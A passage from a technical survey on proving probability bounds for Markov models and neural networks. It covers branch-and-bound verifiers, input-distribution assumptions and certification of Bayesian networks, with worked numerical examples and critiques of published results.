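Scenario bounds also avoid a prior, but they need samples from the distribution the system will face in use. When Badings and colleagues made northbound wind twice as likely as wind in other directions, the drone's guaranteed share of days fell from 90.6% to 77.0%. A bound computed from one region's weather therefore may not hold in another region.

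### Missing states, wrong structure and change

All these methods take the list of states as given, and most also take the possible transitions as given. If an event occurs in a fraction $r$ of recorded steps, the probability that it is absent from $N$ independent steps is $(1-r)^N$. An event that occurs once in 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 records. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) uses this formula for programs that language models write to simulate games. If the sample contains no case of a rule, no learner can recover the rule from the sample alone. In the paper's experiments, the language models did not infer a rule missing from their instructions even when the sample contained examples of it.

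If every possible transition has probability at least 0.01, for example, then 459 visits to a state reveal any given successor with probability at least 99%. One can reserve part of the allowed error probability for the chance of missing a transition. Kueffner and colleagues note that without such a minimum, no general guarantee about "eventually" is possible. A deadline limits the effect of a missed transition, because a transition with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step can change the result over $h$ steps by at most $h\varepsilon$.

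A model can also have the right states but assume too short a memory. Suppose a detector misses one object in ten, but after a miss it misses the next object half the time. A model that treats detections as independent gives two misses in a row a probability of $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$, but the true figure is 5%. More data will narrow the interval around the 0.1, which is already correct, but won't correct the 1%. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (2026) describes the general case, in which the true process has a longer memory than the models we fit, and the best fit is the true process truncated to the models' shorter memory.

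The projection onto shared parameters can sometimes show that the assumed structure is wrong. If no parameter values agree with all the intervals, the region $\mathcal{U}$ is empty, which happens with probability at most $\delta$ when the formulas are right. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore treat an empty region as evidence against the model and return to the original intervals. A nonempty region is only weak evidence that the formulas are right, since wrong formulas may still fit the data.

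Finally, the system may change after the measurements. Suppose the arm's grip wears out after 1,000 trials and $x$ drops from 0.9 to 0.8. If the next 200 trials bring 160 successes, the combined record is 1,060 in 1,200, and the lower end of the 95% interval is 0.864. The arm still passes, although its satisfaction probability is now only 0.667. Brorholt and colleagues assume a static environment, and Kueffner and colleagues leave changing probabilities to future work. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses intervals that can move outside their earlier range when new data conflict with the old, so the model can follow a change. However, these intervals have no stated probability of containing the true value, and they can adjust only after the changed system has produced enough data.

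## Proving bounds for a neural network with random inputs

A neural network with continuous inputs has no list of states for which we could write down equations. To bound its satisfaction probability, we can divide the inputs into boxes and try to prove, for each box, that all its inputs are safe or that all are unsafe. A tiny network with two inputs shows how this works:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2-1).$$

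The inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and an output is safe if it is at most 0.5. The output exceeds 0.5 only when $x_1+x_2 > 1.5$, a triangle of area 0.125 in one corner of the unit square, so the satisfaction probability is 0.875. In a network with hundreds of units, the safe region can consist of a huge number of pieces, and its volume is no longer easy to calculate.

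### From boxes to bounds

Cut the unit square into four equal boxes. In the box with $x_1$ from 0.5 to 1 and $x_2$ from 0 to 0.5, the sum $x_1+x_2-1$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the output lies between 0 and 0.5. That proves the whole box safe. The method behind this step is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in the network with a range and carries the ranges through the layers. (Where a weight is negative, the upper end of the incoming range determines the lower end of the result.)

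| Box | Range of $f$ | Status | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1 \le 0.5$, $x_2 \le 0.5$ | 0 | safe | 0.25 |
| $x_1 \ge 0.5$, $x_2 \le 0.5$ | 0 to 0.5 | safe | 0.25 |
| $x_1 \le 0.5$, $x_2 \ge 0.5$ | 0 to 0.5 | safe | 0.25 |
| $x_1 \ge 0.5$, $x_2 \ge 0.5$ | 0 to 1 | undecided | 0.25 |

The lower bound on the satisfaction probability is the total probability of the safe boxes, 0.75. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes. There are none yet, so the upper bound is 1.

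We now split the undecided box into four. The quarter with both inputs below 0.75 is safe. The quarter with both above 0.75 is unsafe, apart from a single corner point with probability zero. The other two remain undecided. Each quarter has probability 0.0625, so the bounds are now 0.8125 and 0.9375.

These bounds prove a requirement with threshold 0.8 and refute one with threshold 0.95, but leave 0.9 undecided. Two more rounds narrow the bounds to 0.859 and 0.891, which refutes 0.9. Each round halves the gap, so every threshold except 0.875 is eventually decided. The network meets the requirement at exactly 0.875, but the lower bound approaches that value without ever reaching it.

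The bounds are proved only if each range covers a whole box. The centres of the original four boxes all have safe outputs, so an analysis that used each centre to represent its box would give a satisfaction probability of 1. *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026) proposes representing groups of inputs by their centres in this way and following the centres through the network. This can help people see how data flow through the layers, but it doesn't give proved bounds.

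### Tighter ranges from linear bounds

Interval arithmetic ignores how quantities depend on each other. Take $\mathrm{relu}(x+1) - \mathrm{relu}(x)$ with $x$ between 0 and 1. Both ReLUs are active, so the difference is always 1. Interval arithmetic computes a range of 1 to 2 for the first term and 0 to 1 for the second, which gives a range of 0 to 2 for the difference. In a deep network this overestimation builds up from layer to layer, so the boxes have to be very small before any of them can be decided.

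Linear bound propagation carries formulas through the network instead of ranges. It would write the two terms as $x+1$ and $x$, subtract, and get 1. A complication arises when the number $z$ entering a ReLU can be negative or positive within the box, because the ReLU then has a kink and no single line describes it. The method encloses it between two lines. For $z$ between −1 and 1, one can use $z$ as the lower line and $(z+1)/2$ as the upper one. In the example with two inputs, this gives

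$$x_1+x_2-1 \;\le\; f(x_1,x_2) \;\le\; \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)$$

on the whole unit square. CROWN, a widely used method of this type, computes such lines for networks with many layers and several kinds of activation function.

### Branch and bound with probabilities

Boetius and colleagues combine these ingredients in an algorithm called PV. It is a form of branch and bound, a general scheme that splits a problem into parts ("branches") and drops each part as soon as a bound settles it. To bound one probability $p = \mathbb{P}[g(x,\mathrm{net}(x)) \ge 0]$, the algorithm starts with the entire input space as one box and the bounds 0 and 1, and then repeats these steps:

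1. Select the undecided boxes with the highest probability, since deciding them would tighten the bounds most. The algorithm handles a whole batch at once.
2. Use CROWN to bound $g$ on each selected box.
3. If the lower bound on $g$ is at least 0, the box is safe, so add its probability to the lower bound on $p$. If the upper bound on $g$ is negative, the box is unsafe, so subtract its probability from the upper bound on $p$.
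4. Split each box that is still undecided along one input.

How the algorithm splits a box depends on the type of input. It halves a bounded range. It cuts a range with no upper limit, such as income, at 1, then at 2, 4, 8 and so on, until the remaining infinite piece is too improbable to matter. For a categorical input such as occupation, it puts one category in one new box and the rest in the other.

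The choice of input to split has a large effect on speed. A simple rule splits the longest side of the box. BaBSB instead tries a split along every input, estimates the resulting bounds with fast interval arithmetic, and picks the most promising split. Boetius and colleagues found that BaBSB works better in practice.

Boxes are convenient because their probabilities are easy to calculate. If the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its individual ranges. The calculation is also easy for mixtures of such distributions and for Bayesian networks, which describe how each variable depends on a few others. If the inputs are normal but correlated, one can write them as a linear function of independent normal variables and add that function to the network as an extra first layer.

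When a requirement involves several probabilities, the algorithm bounds each one in a separate process and regularly inserts the current bounds into the requirement's formula. In the hiring network from earlier, $p_1 = 0.12$, $p_2 = 0.4$, $p_3 = 0.24$ and $p_4 = 0.6$, and the ratio $p_1p_4/(p_2p_3)$ must be at least 0.8. The group sizes $p_2$ and $p_4$ don't depend on the network, so one split on the protected attribute gives them exactly. If the bounds are 0.11 and 0.13 for $p_1$ and 0.23 and 0.25 for $p_3$, the ratio is between 0.66 and 0.85, which is inconclusive because that range includes 0.8. Once the bounds have shrunk to 0.115 and 0.125 for $p_1$ and to 0.235 and 0.245 for $p_3$, the ratio is at most 0.798. The network therefore violates the requirement, and the algorithm can stop without computing either probability precisely.

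### When the answer is right, and when there is one

The algorithm is sound, meaning that its verdicts are correct, if the method for bounding $g$ always gives valid bounds. Each box counted as safe or unsafe is then classified correctly, and the boxes don't overlap. Soundness doesn't depend on the rules for selecting and splitting boxes, though a poor rule can waste time.

The algorithm is complete if it always reaches a verdict in finite time, which requires more assumptions. The bounds on $g$ must converge to its exact value as a box shrinks to a point. Splitting must eventually shrink a box along every input, and the algorithm must eventually select every box with positive probability. Boetius and colleagues also exclude requirements that the network meets with exact equality, like the threshold of 0.875 above, and assume that $g$ equals 0 with probability zero. They call these last two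 restrictions mild because one can shift a threshold very slightly.

BaBSB doesn't satisfy the splitting condition because it might neglect some input forever. The experiments used BaBSB, so the completeness theorem doesn't cover them, but their verdicts are still sound. Splitting the longest side at every $k$-th step restores the completeness guarantee and was about as fast.

Rounding error is a more practical problem. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the program adds many small probabilities in floating point and doesn't account for the error. As with Markov chains, a result very close to the threshold therefore needs a margin.

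### What it can solve

The earlier tool FairSquare uses a logic solver to search for boxes. Its fairness benchmark has networks with two or three inputs and one or two hidden units. On the problems that both tools solved, PV took a median of 4 seconds and FairSquare 44 seconds on the same computer. PV also solved four problems on which FairSquare ran out of time after 15 minutes.

A harder test is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks for avoiding collisions between crewless aircraft. Each has five input variables and six hidden layers of 50 units. For 25 inputs, Boetius and colleagues bounded the probability of each of the five possible outputs under small random disturbances. This took 21 seconds per problem on average, compared with the 33 minutes reported for SpaceScanner, an earlier tool run on a faster computer. The two sets of problems differed because Boetius and colleagues had to choose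 new inputs. The disturbances affected only two of the five input variables, which makes the problems much easier than the size of the networks suggests.

In another experiment, on the probability that a network violates a standard safety property when its inputs are uniformly distributed, the bounds tightened slowly:

| Network | Bounds after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact value | Time for exact value |
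| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
| 4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

The exact values come from ProVe_SLR, which keeps splitting until nothing is undecided. Checking the probability against a threshold doesn't require splitting that far. If the requirement allows violations with probability at most 3%, network 4,3 passes after ten seconds and network 4,9 within a minute. Network 5,8 takes longer but passes within an hour.

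Progress is slow because the undecided boxes lie along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. With two inputs, the boundary is a line, so halving the boxes' side length doubles the number along it. With $n$ inputs, the number grows by a factor of $2^{n-1}$, so halving the gap takes about 16 times the work for five inputs and 256 times for nine. For networks 4,3 and 5,8, running for an hour instead of a minute narrowed the gap by a factor of 2.6. By this rule of thumb, that should take about 45 times the work, and it took 60 times as long.

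Boetius and colleagues used the MiniACSIncome benchmark to measure how the number of inputs affects running time. Its networks predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the requirement is demographic parity between the sexes. The smallest version has only sex as an input, while the largest has eight inputs with 2.4 billion possible combinations of values. With up to three inputs, trying all combinations was faster than PV. PV handled up to seven inputs in less than 30 minutes but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight.

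The size of the network mattered much less. With four inputs, the running time barely changed when the network had one layer of 10,000 units or ten layers of ten units. These timings may be too optimistic, because the larger networks predicted no better than the small ones and their boundaries between "yes" and "no" may have been just as simple.

### Why the general problem is hard

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) put the inputs on a finite grid and ask how many grid points violate a property. They prove that this problem is #P-complete. The class #P contains the problems of counting solutions when each proposed solution is easy to check, such as counting the true/false assignments that satisfy a logical formula.

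A network can encode such a formula. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are inputs that equal 0 or 1, then

$$1 - \mathrm{relu}\big(1 - a - b - (1-c)\big)$$

is 1 when "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$" is true and 0 otherwise. Further units can test whether all the clauses of a formula are true. Let the $n$ inputs be independent coin flips. The probability that the network reports "all true" is then the number of satisfying assignments divided by $2^n$, so a fast way to compute this probability would also be a fast way to count the assignments. Nobody knows one.

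The problem remains even if we ask only for verdicts. There are $2^n+1$ possible counts, and each verdict can rule out about half of those left, so $n+1$ verdicts with well-chosen thresholds would reveal the exact count.

Marzari and colleagues note that the counting version of a hard yes-or-no problem isn't automatically #P-complete. Their proof that counting a network's violating inputs is #P-complete relies on an earlier construction that matches every satisfying assignment with exactly one violating input. They also give an exact counting algorithm, which uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a box contains unsafe inputs, safe inputs or both, and splits the box if it contains both. In a two-input example with 10,201 grid points, the algorithm finds 8,951 violations, but it takes far too long on moderately large networks.

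Hardness results are about the worst case. As Boetius and colleagues point out, they don't determine which problems one can solve in practice.

### Splitting on hidden units

Splitting the inputs does not use the structure of the network. Each ReLU unit is either off and outputs 0, or on and outputs its input unchanged. If we fix the state of every unit, the network is a linear function.

The example with two inputs has a single unit. The unit is off when $x_1+x_2 < 1$, which has probability 0.5, and the output is then 0, which is safe. When the unit is on, the output is $x_1+x_2-1$. The probability that the unit is on and the output is safe is 0.375, so the total probability of a safe output is 0.875. A single split on the unit gives this value exactly, while bounds computed with boxes only approach it.

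*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) applies this idea to larger networks, using linear bounds for the units whose state is still undecided. In the example, the two lines from above bound the satisfaction probability before any split. The upper line is at most 0.5 when $x_1+x_2 \le 1$, and the lower line exceeds 0.5 when $x_1+x_2 > 1.5$, so the probability is between 0.5 and 0.875. An earlier method, PROVEN, stops at this point. BaB-prob then picks the case with the widest gap between its bounds and splits it on another unit.

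A network has finitely many units, so the procedure must end, and Wang and Tsiotras prove that it is sound and complete for ReLU networks. The worst case is exponential, with up to $2^k$ combinations of states for $k$ units. Splitting units layer by layer keeps the conditions for each case exact, and this order worked best for fully connected networks. For convolutional image networks, it worked better to start with units whose split was expected to improve the bounds a lot.

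However, the resulting regions have slanted sides, so one can no longer compute their probabilities by multiplying the probabilities of ranges. Exact computation is slow with hundreds of inputs, so Wang and Tsiotras estimated the probabilities in their experiments by random sampling, with a confidence level above 0.9999 for nearly all problems. The theorem applies to exact probabilities, so the verdicts in the experiments are statistical and not proofs.

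They tested whether networks keep their correct answer with probability at least 0.95 when the input has a little normally distributed noise. The table shows the share of problems that each method decided within two minutes, with the better of two versions of BaB-prob:

| Benchmark | Inputs | PV | BaB-prob |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linearizenn | 4 | 100% | 95.0% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92.5% | 48.4% |
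| SafeNLP (text) | 30 | 41.5% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 3,072 | 7.0% | 57.0% |

Splitting the inputs works better in the first two rows, where there are few inputs, and splitting on units works much better in the others. For recognizing handwritten digits with six hidden layers of 256 units, BaB-prob decided all 30 problems in about six seconds each, while PV decided 23%. With ten layers of 1,024 units, BaB-prob decided 57% and PV 7%. The noise in these tests was very small, so most units probably stay on or stay off throughout, which leaves few to split. Larger noise would likely make the problems much harder.

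### Choosing the boxes with samples

Halving cuts a box in the middle, regardless of where the boundary runs. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples to find better places to cut. The method runs the network on random points from an undecided box and keeps mainly those whose outputs are close to the limit. It then fits a regression tree, a model that predicts a number by repeatedly comparing one input with a cut-off. Each leaf of the tree is a box, which CROWN checks. The samples only affect the choice of boxes, so an unlucky sample slows the method but doesn't affect the soundness of the bounds.

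The method requires normally distributed inputs. On nine ACAS Xu networks, the gap between its lower and upper bounds ranged from 0.015 to 0.076, and it took between 47 seconds and six and a half minutes. ProbStar, a tool from 2023 that follows sets of inputs through the network, left gaps of 0.046 to 0.120 and usually took longer. For network 2-2, for example, the new method gave bounds of 0.924 and 0.992, and ProbStar gave 0.893 and 0.980. Both pairs are sound bounds on the same probability, so together they show that it lies between 0.924 and 0.980.

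A basic branch and bound that always halves the longest side timed out after two hours on all nine networks. This result doesn't show how the method compares with PV at its best, because PV's experiments used the better splitting rule.

The gaps remain wide with more inputs. Li and colleagues also tested controllers for landing a rocket, with nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 units. The gap was 0.08 after 13 seconds in the best case but 0.65 in the worst, which leaves most thresholds undecided. The program stops refining a box once its probability is below 0.001, so a gap of 0.65 means at least 650 undecided boxes remain. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method still suffers from the curse of dimensionality.

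### If the inputs follow another distribution

Every bound so far assumes a particular input distribution. If both inputs of the small example are uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1 in use, instead of between 0 and 1, the satisfaction probability falls from 0.875 to 0.5.

A wrong assumption about how the inputs depend on each other is enough to cause such an error. Suppose each input is still uniform between 0 and 1. If the two inputs are always equal, the satisfaction probability is 0.75, and if they always add up to 1, it is 1. The least favourable dependence brings it arbitrarily close to 0.5. The proof for threshold 0.8 was correct for independent inputs, but it would mislead anyone whose inputs tend to be high together.

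This seems to me the most serious limitation of these methods, since the true distribution is rarely available.

Boetius and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network to census data to get the input distribution for MiniACSIncome, so their proofs are about applicants drawn from this fitted model. The fitted model has the same problems as a Markov chain with estimated transition probabilities.

The same boxes can be used for other input distributions, because whether a box is safe does not depend on the distribution. Only the probability of each box changes, and one can recalculate it without running the network again. In the example with seven boxes, moving both inputs to the range from 0.5 to 1 changes the lower bound from 0.8125 to 0.25 and the upper bound from 0.9375 to 0.75. The new bounds are correct but loose, because the undecided boxes now have half of the total probability and need further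 splitting.

If the assumed distribution gets no event's probability wrong by more than $\delta$, we can subtract $\delta$ from the lower bound on the satisfaction probability and still have a valid bound. A lower bound of 0.8125 then proves a threshold of 0.8 for any $\delta$ up to 0.0125. Such a small $\delta$ is hard to justify from data when there are many inputs.

Another reply is to check several distributions, for example one for day traffic and one for night traffic. The general form used by Boetius and colleagues allows this, because each probability in a requirement can have its own input distribution. This takes roughly one run per distribution. If the satisfaction probability is at least $t$ under each distribution, it is also at least $t$ under every mixture of them, since the mixture's probability is a weighted average of theirs. This result doesn't extend to demographic parity,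 where a ratio of rates can be acceptable by day and by night but not for the two combined. The checks also don't cover distributions outside the mixtures, such as traffic in fog.

In *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026) compute bounds that hold for every input distribution compatible with what we know. They divide the range of each input into intervals and set a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each interval. The intervals and their limits form an interval belief structure. They also allow lower and upper limits on the copula, the function that describes how the inputs depend on each other.

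The four boxes at the start of the section show what such limited knowledge does to a bound. Only the box with both inputs above 0.5 was undecided, so the lower bound is 1 minus the highest probability this box can have:

| Probability that each input is above 0.5 | Dependence | Highest probability of the undecided box | Lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | independent | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | independent | 0.36 | 0.64 |
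| 0.5 | unknown | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | unknown | 0.6 | 0.4 |

More splitting won't help in the third row if the inputs are uniform, because some forms of dependence bring the satisfaction probability down to almost 0.5. Proving a higher threshold would require more information about the inputs.

The method of Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues carries these limits through the network layer by layer, and the computation required grows exponentially. With ten intervals for each of five inputs, a unit in the first layer can have 100,000 intervals, one for each combination. The grid that describes the dependence among 50 such units would have up to $10^{250}$ cells. The method will need to merge intervals, which loosens the bounds, and it has no implementation yet. For now, checking a handful of plausible distributions is more practical, provided that they are listed with the result.

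## Networks with random weights or random internal draws

The distribution fitted to the weights of a Bayesian neural network is usually a Gaussian in which the weights are independent and each has its own mean and standard deviation. Variational inference, a common fitting method, adjusts the means and standard deviations to bring the Gaussian as close as possible to the posterior. A requirement sets a threshold for $P_{\text{safe}}$, the probability that a network drawn from the distribution is safe on every input in a set $T$. We can again prove bounds on this probability using boxes, which now contain weights.

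### Boxes of safe weights

Consider a network with a single weight, $f(x) = wx$. The weight is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, the inputs range from 0 to 1, and an output is safe if it is at most 1.5. The network is safe on all inputs exactly when $w \le 1.5$, so

$$P_{\text{safe}} = \Phi\left(\frac{1.5-1}{0.2}\right) = \Phi(2.5) \approx 0.9938,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $z$.

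Wicker and colleagues apply the same reasoning to larger networks. Let $H$ be the set of all weight vectors whose network is safe on the whole of $T$. A drawn network is safe exactly when its weights lie in $H$. If $q$ is the density of the fitted distribution, then

$$P_{\text{safe}} = \int_H q(w)\,dw.$$

For a real network, $H$ is far too complicated to compute. Even two weights can give it a curved boundary. In an example from Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, the network is $\mathrm{relu}(w_2\,\mathrm{relu}(w_1 x))$, the input is 1, and outputs up to 1 are safe. The boundary is then the curve $w_1w_2 = 1$ for positive weights. But any part of $H$ gives a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$, so the algorithm collects boxes that lie inside it:

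1. Draw a weight vector from the distribution.
2. Put a box around it, wider for weights with a larger spread.
3. Compute a range that contains the output for every input in $T$ and every weight vector in the box.
4. Keep the box if the whole range is safe, and discard it otherwise.
5. After many draws, merge overlapping boxes so that nothing counts twice, and add up the probabilities of the resulting disjoint boxes.

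Step 3 extends the interval and linear bounds from the previous section. A layer now multiplies a range of weights by a range of inputs, and the smallest and largest results are among the four products of the endpoints. In the example, the box $[0.5, 1.5]$ and the inputs $[0, 1]$ give the products 0, 0, 0.5 and 1.5, so the output lies between 0 and 1.5 and the box is safe.

For step 5, let weight $j$ have mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, and let box $i$ allow it to range from $l_j^i$ to $u_j^i$. Then

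$$P_{\text{safe}} \ge \sum_i \prod_j \frac12\left(\mathrm{erf}\frac{\mu_j - l_j^i}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_j} - \mathrm{erf}\frac{\mu_j - u_j^i}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_j}\right).$$

Each factor is the probability that one weight falls in its interval, written with the error function erf. We can multiply the factors because the weights are independent.

The box $[0.5, 1.5]$ reaches 2.5 standard deviations in each direction and has probability 0.9876. If the threshold were 0.99, the verdict would be inconclusive, because the box leaves out the safe weights below 0.5. Adding the box $[-0.5, 0.5]$ raises the bound to 0.9938, which proves the requirement.

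### A thousand weights

Suppose a network has 1,000 independent weights and a safe box contains each of them with probability 0.9876. The probability that the box contains all of them is $0.9876^{1000}$, or about 4 in a million. Drawing more boxes won't solve this, because no box of the same size has a higher probability than the one centred on the means. A bound of 0.9 would therefore take at least 240,000 disjoint boxes. As Batten and colleagues point out, the number needed grows exponentially with the number of weights.

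A single larger box can contain 90% of the probability if it reaches 3.9 standard deviations in each direction for 1,000 weights, or 5.3 for a million. But such a box is hard to prove safe, because it includes the case where all the weights are at their worst values together. Suppose a unit adds up 1,000 inputs equal to 1, each multiplied by a weight with standard deviation $\sigma$. The sum has a standard deviation of about $32\sigma$, but within the box it can differ from its mean by nearly $3{,}900\sigma$.

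This approach can therefore certify a large network only if its weights hardly vary, as is the case for most test networks in this literature. For example, Batten and colleagues report weight standard deviations of about $10^{-5}$ for the handwriting networks they took from Wicker and colleagues.

### The 2020 results and their correction

Wicker and colleagues tested their algorithm on three tasks:

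- For the curve $y = x^3$, they used a network with 128 hidden units. The bounds were highest where the fitted curve is flat.
- For collision avoidance between aircraft, the network had one hidden layer of 512 units. The reported bounds on four properties were between 0.970 and 0.9999. Linear bounds gave slightly higher values than intervals (0.987 instead of 0.970 on one property) but took about five times as long.
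- For handwritten digits, the networks had one or two hidden layers and up to more than a million weights. With two layers of 256 units, the reported bound exceeded 0.9 for more than half of 100 images. With two layers of 512, the average was within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks.

These values are only of historical interest, because Batten and colleagues found an error in the program. The correct formula multiplies the probabilities within each box and then adds up the boxes. The program instead combined the intervals of all boxes for each weight separately, and then multiplied across weights. Suppose there are two weights and two boxes, one containing the lower half of each weight's distribution and the other containing the upper half. Each box has probability 0.25, so the bound should be 0.5. The program would return 1, because it also counts the unchecked combinations of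 one weight's lower half with the other's upper half.

The published algorithm is correct, but the published numbers overstate what it proved. Batten and colleagues reran it with the error fixed and compared it with two improved versions. The first enlarges a small box step by step until the safety check fails. The second also uses the gradient of the output to enlarge the box further in directions that seem harmless. In the one-weight example, the first version might start at $w = 1$ and move both ends by 0.1 per step, reaching $[0.5, 1.5]$. Lowering $w$ never makes an output unsafe, so the second version can move the lower end faster. If it moves that end twice as fast, it reaches $[0, 1.5]$, which has probability 0.9938.

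The table gives the average certified lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ over 50 digit images. All versions had the same number of safety checks per image.

| Hidden layers | Largest change per pixel | Fixed boxes, corrected | Growing boxes | Growing boxes with gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × 128 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
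| 2 × 512 | 0.001 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| 2 × 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

None of the methods could certify anything for the last network, which has almost two million weights. The averages also don't show how sharply the bounds split between high and low values. For a network with one layer of 256 units, the bound was above 99.9% or below 0.1% for 89% of the correctly classified images.

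No tighter method for bounding $P_{\text{safe}}$ with weight boxes seems to have appeared since. The newer verifiers by Wang and Tsiotras and by Li and colleagues apply to networks with fixed weights and random inputs.

### Upper bounds and the verdict "violated"

A lower bound alone can never show that a network violates its requirement. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, therefore also collect boxes of unsafe weights. If disjoint boxes $K_1, K_2, \dots$ contain only unsafe weight vectors, then

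$$P_{\text{safe}} \le 1 - \sum_i P(K_i).$$

A box of weights is unsafe if a single input makes every network in the box fail. To find such an input, the method searches $T$ for an input on which the sampled network gives a bad output. It then computes the range of outputs for that input over all weights in the box. In the one-weight example, every network with a weight from just above 1.5 up to 2.5 fails on the input $x = 1$. These weights have a total probability of 0.0062, so $P_{\text{safe}}$ is at most 0.9938, which violates a requirement that it be at least 0.995.

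The main experiment covers 40 collision-avoidance networks with 125 hidden units each. The paper divides their inputs into 1.8 million boxes and reports that $P_{\text{safe}}$ is above 0.98 for 74% of these and below 0.05 for about 21%. These percentages don't fit the paper's settings of five weight boxes per case, each reaching 2.5 standard deviations from its centre. The networks have more than 1,000 weights, so by the paper's formula five such boxes have a total probability of at most 2 in 100,000, which is far too little to establish either bound. The upper-bound method is valid, but someone would need to reproduce these figures before anyone relies on them.

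### Averaged predictions and sampled weights

$P_{\text{safe}}$ describes a single drawn network. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, point out that users of Bayesian networks normally average the predictions over the weights, so the average is what needs a guarantee. Weight boxes can provide one, and the boxes needn't be safe. For each box, compute the lowest confidence in the correct class over all its weights and all inputs in $T$. Multiply each of these values by the probability of its box, add them up, and count all remaining weights as confidence 0. For example, three boxes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and lowest confidences 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 give

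$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.65.$$

The averaged prediction is then correct for every input in $T$, even though some networks in the third box may be wrong.

Berrada and colleagues compute tighter bounds on the average with an optimization method that accounts for the distribution of each layer's outputs. For the digit network with one layer of 512 units, their method certified 74.6% of images, compared with 60.2% for linear bounds, but took about nine minutes per image instead of 16 seconds. For the network with two layers of 1,024 units, where the bounds on $P_{\text{safe}}$ were all 0, their method certified 42.4% of images.

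However, their method needs bounded weights, so they truncate each weight's distribution at three standard deviations. With 1,000 weights, about 93% of draws from the original Gaussian have at least one weight outside these limits. The guarantee therefore applies to a network that uses the truncated distribution.

Sampling avoids the problem of scale if a guarantee that holds only with a stated confidence is acceptable. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) draws weight vectors and checks each resulting network with a verifier for fixed-weight networks. If the verifier proves that all 500 drawn networks are safe on all of $T$, then $P_{\text{safe}}$ is at least 0.994 with confidence 0.95, however many weights there are. Sampling seems the better choice for any network of realistic size, provided a verifier can handle the individual networks.

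Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, sample the inputs too, so their guarantee does not cover the worst input. They enclose the sampled outputs in a region with a fixed number of flat sides. For ten outputs and 20 sides, about 5,840 independent samples are enough to show, with confidence 0.999, that at most 1% of outputs fall outside the region. They also bound the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 25%, because a network with a good overall average can still make rare but confident mistakes.

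### Random draws inside the network

For networks with fixed weights and random internal draws, Dvijotham and colleagues require a limit on the probability of a bad output, one where $c^\top f(x,z) + d \ge 0$, at every input $x$ in a set $\mathcal{X}$. To prove that such a limit holds, they assume that the components of the random draw $z$ (the latent variable) are independent standard normal variables.

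They choose a box $[\alpha, \beta]$ for $z$ and count every draw outside it as a failure. For draws inside the box, they compute a linear function $g + \nu^\top z$ that is at least as large as $c^\top f(x,z) + d$ for every $x$ in $\mathcal{X}$. A bad output then requires $g + \nu^\top z \ge 0$. Since a linear function of normal variables is itself normal, the probability of this event has a simple formula, and

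$$\mathbb{P}_z\big(c^\top f(x,z) + d \ge 0\big) \le \Phi\left(\frac{g}{\lVert \nu \rVert}\right) + \mathbb{P}\big(z \notin [\alpha,\beta]\big).$$

For example, let the output be $\mathrm{relu}(x + 0.2z)$ with $x$ between 0 and 1, and let outputs of 1.5 or more be bad. The worst input is $x = 1$, where the true probability of a bad output is 0.0062. The method gives an upper limit of 0.034 with the box from −4 to 4, and 0.012 with the box from −3.5 to 2.8. A smaller box allows a tighter linear function but excludes more draws. Dvijotham and colleagues search for the best compromise by gradient descent. Every choice gives a valid limit, so a poor search only makes the limit looser.

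Because the linear function doesn't contain $x$, the same limit also applies to the probability that a draw produces a bad output for at least one input in $\mathcal{X}$. This guarantee is stronger than the requirement because it puts "with probability" before "for every", as $P_{\text{safe}}$ does.

One test of the method used a neural process, a network that receives a few points of an unknown function and uses a random draw to produce a plausible version of the rest. Its decoder, the part that makes the predictions, had three hidden layers of 64 units. The training functions were cumulative distribution functions, which never decrease. For input intervals of width 0.02, the method computed lower and upper limits that contain the prediction with probability at least 0.99. Both limits generally rose from one interval to the next, as they should for such functions. This small demonstration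 doesn't prove that each drawn function is increasing.

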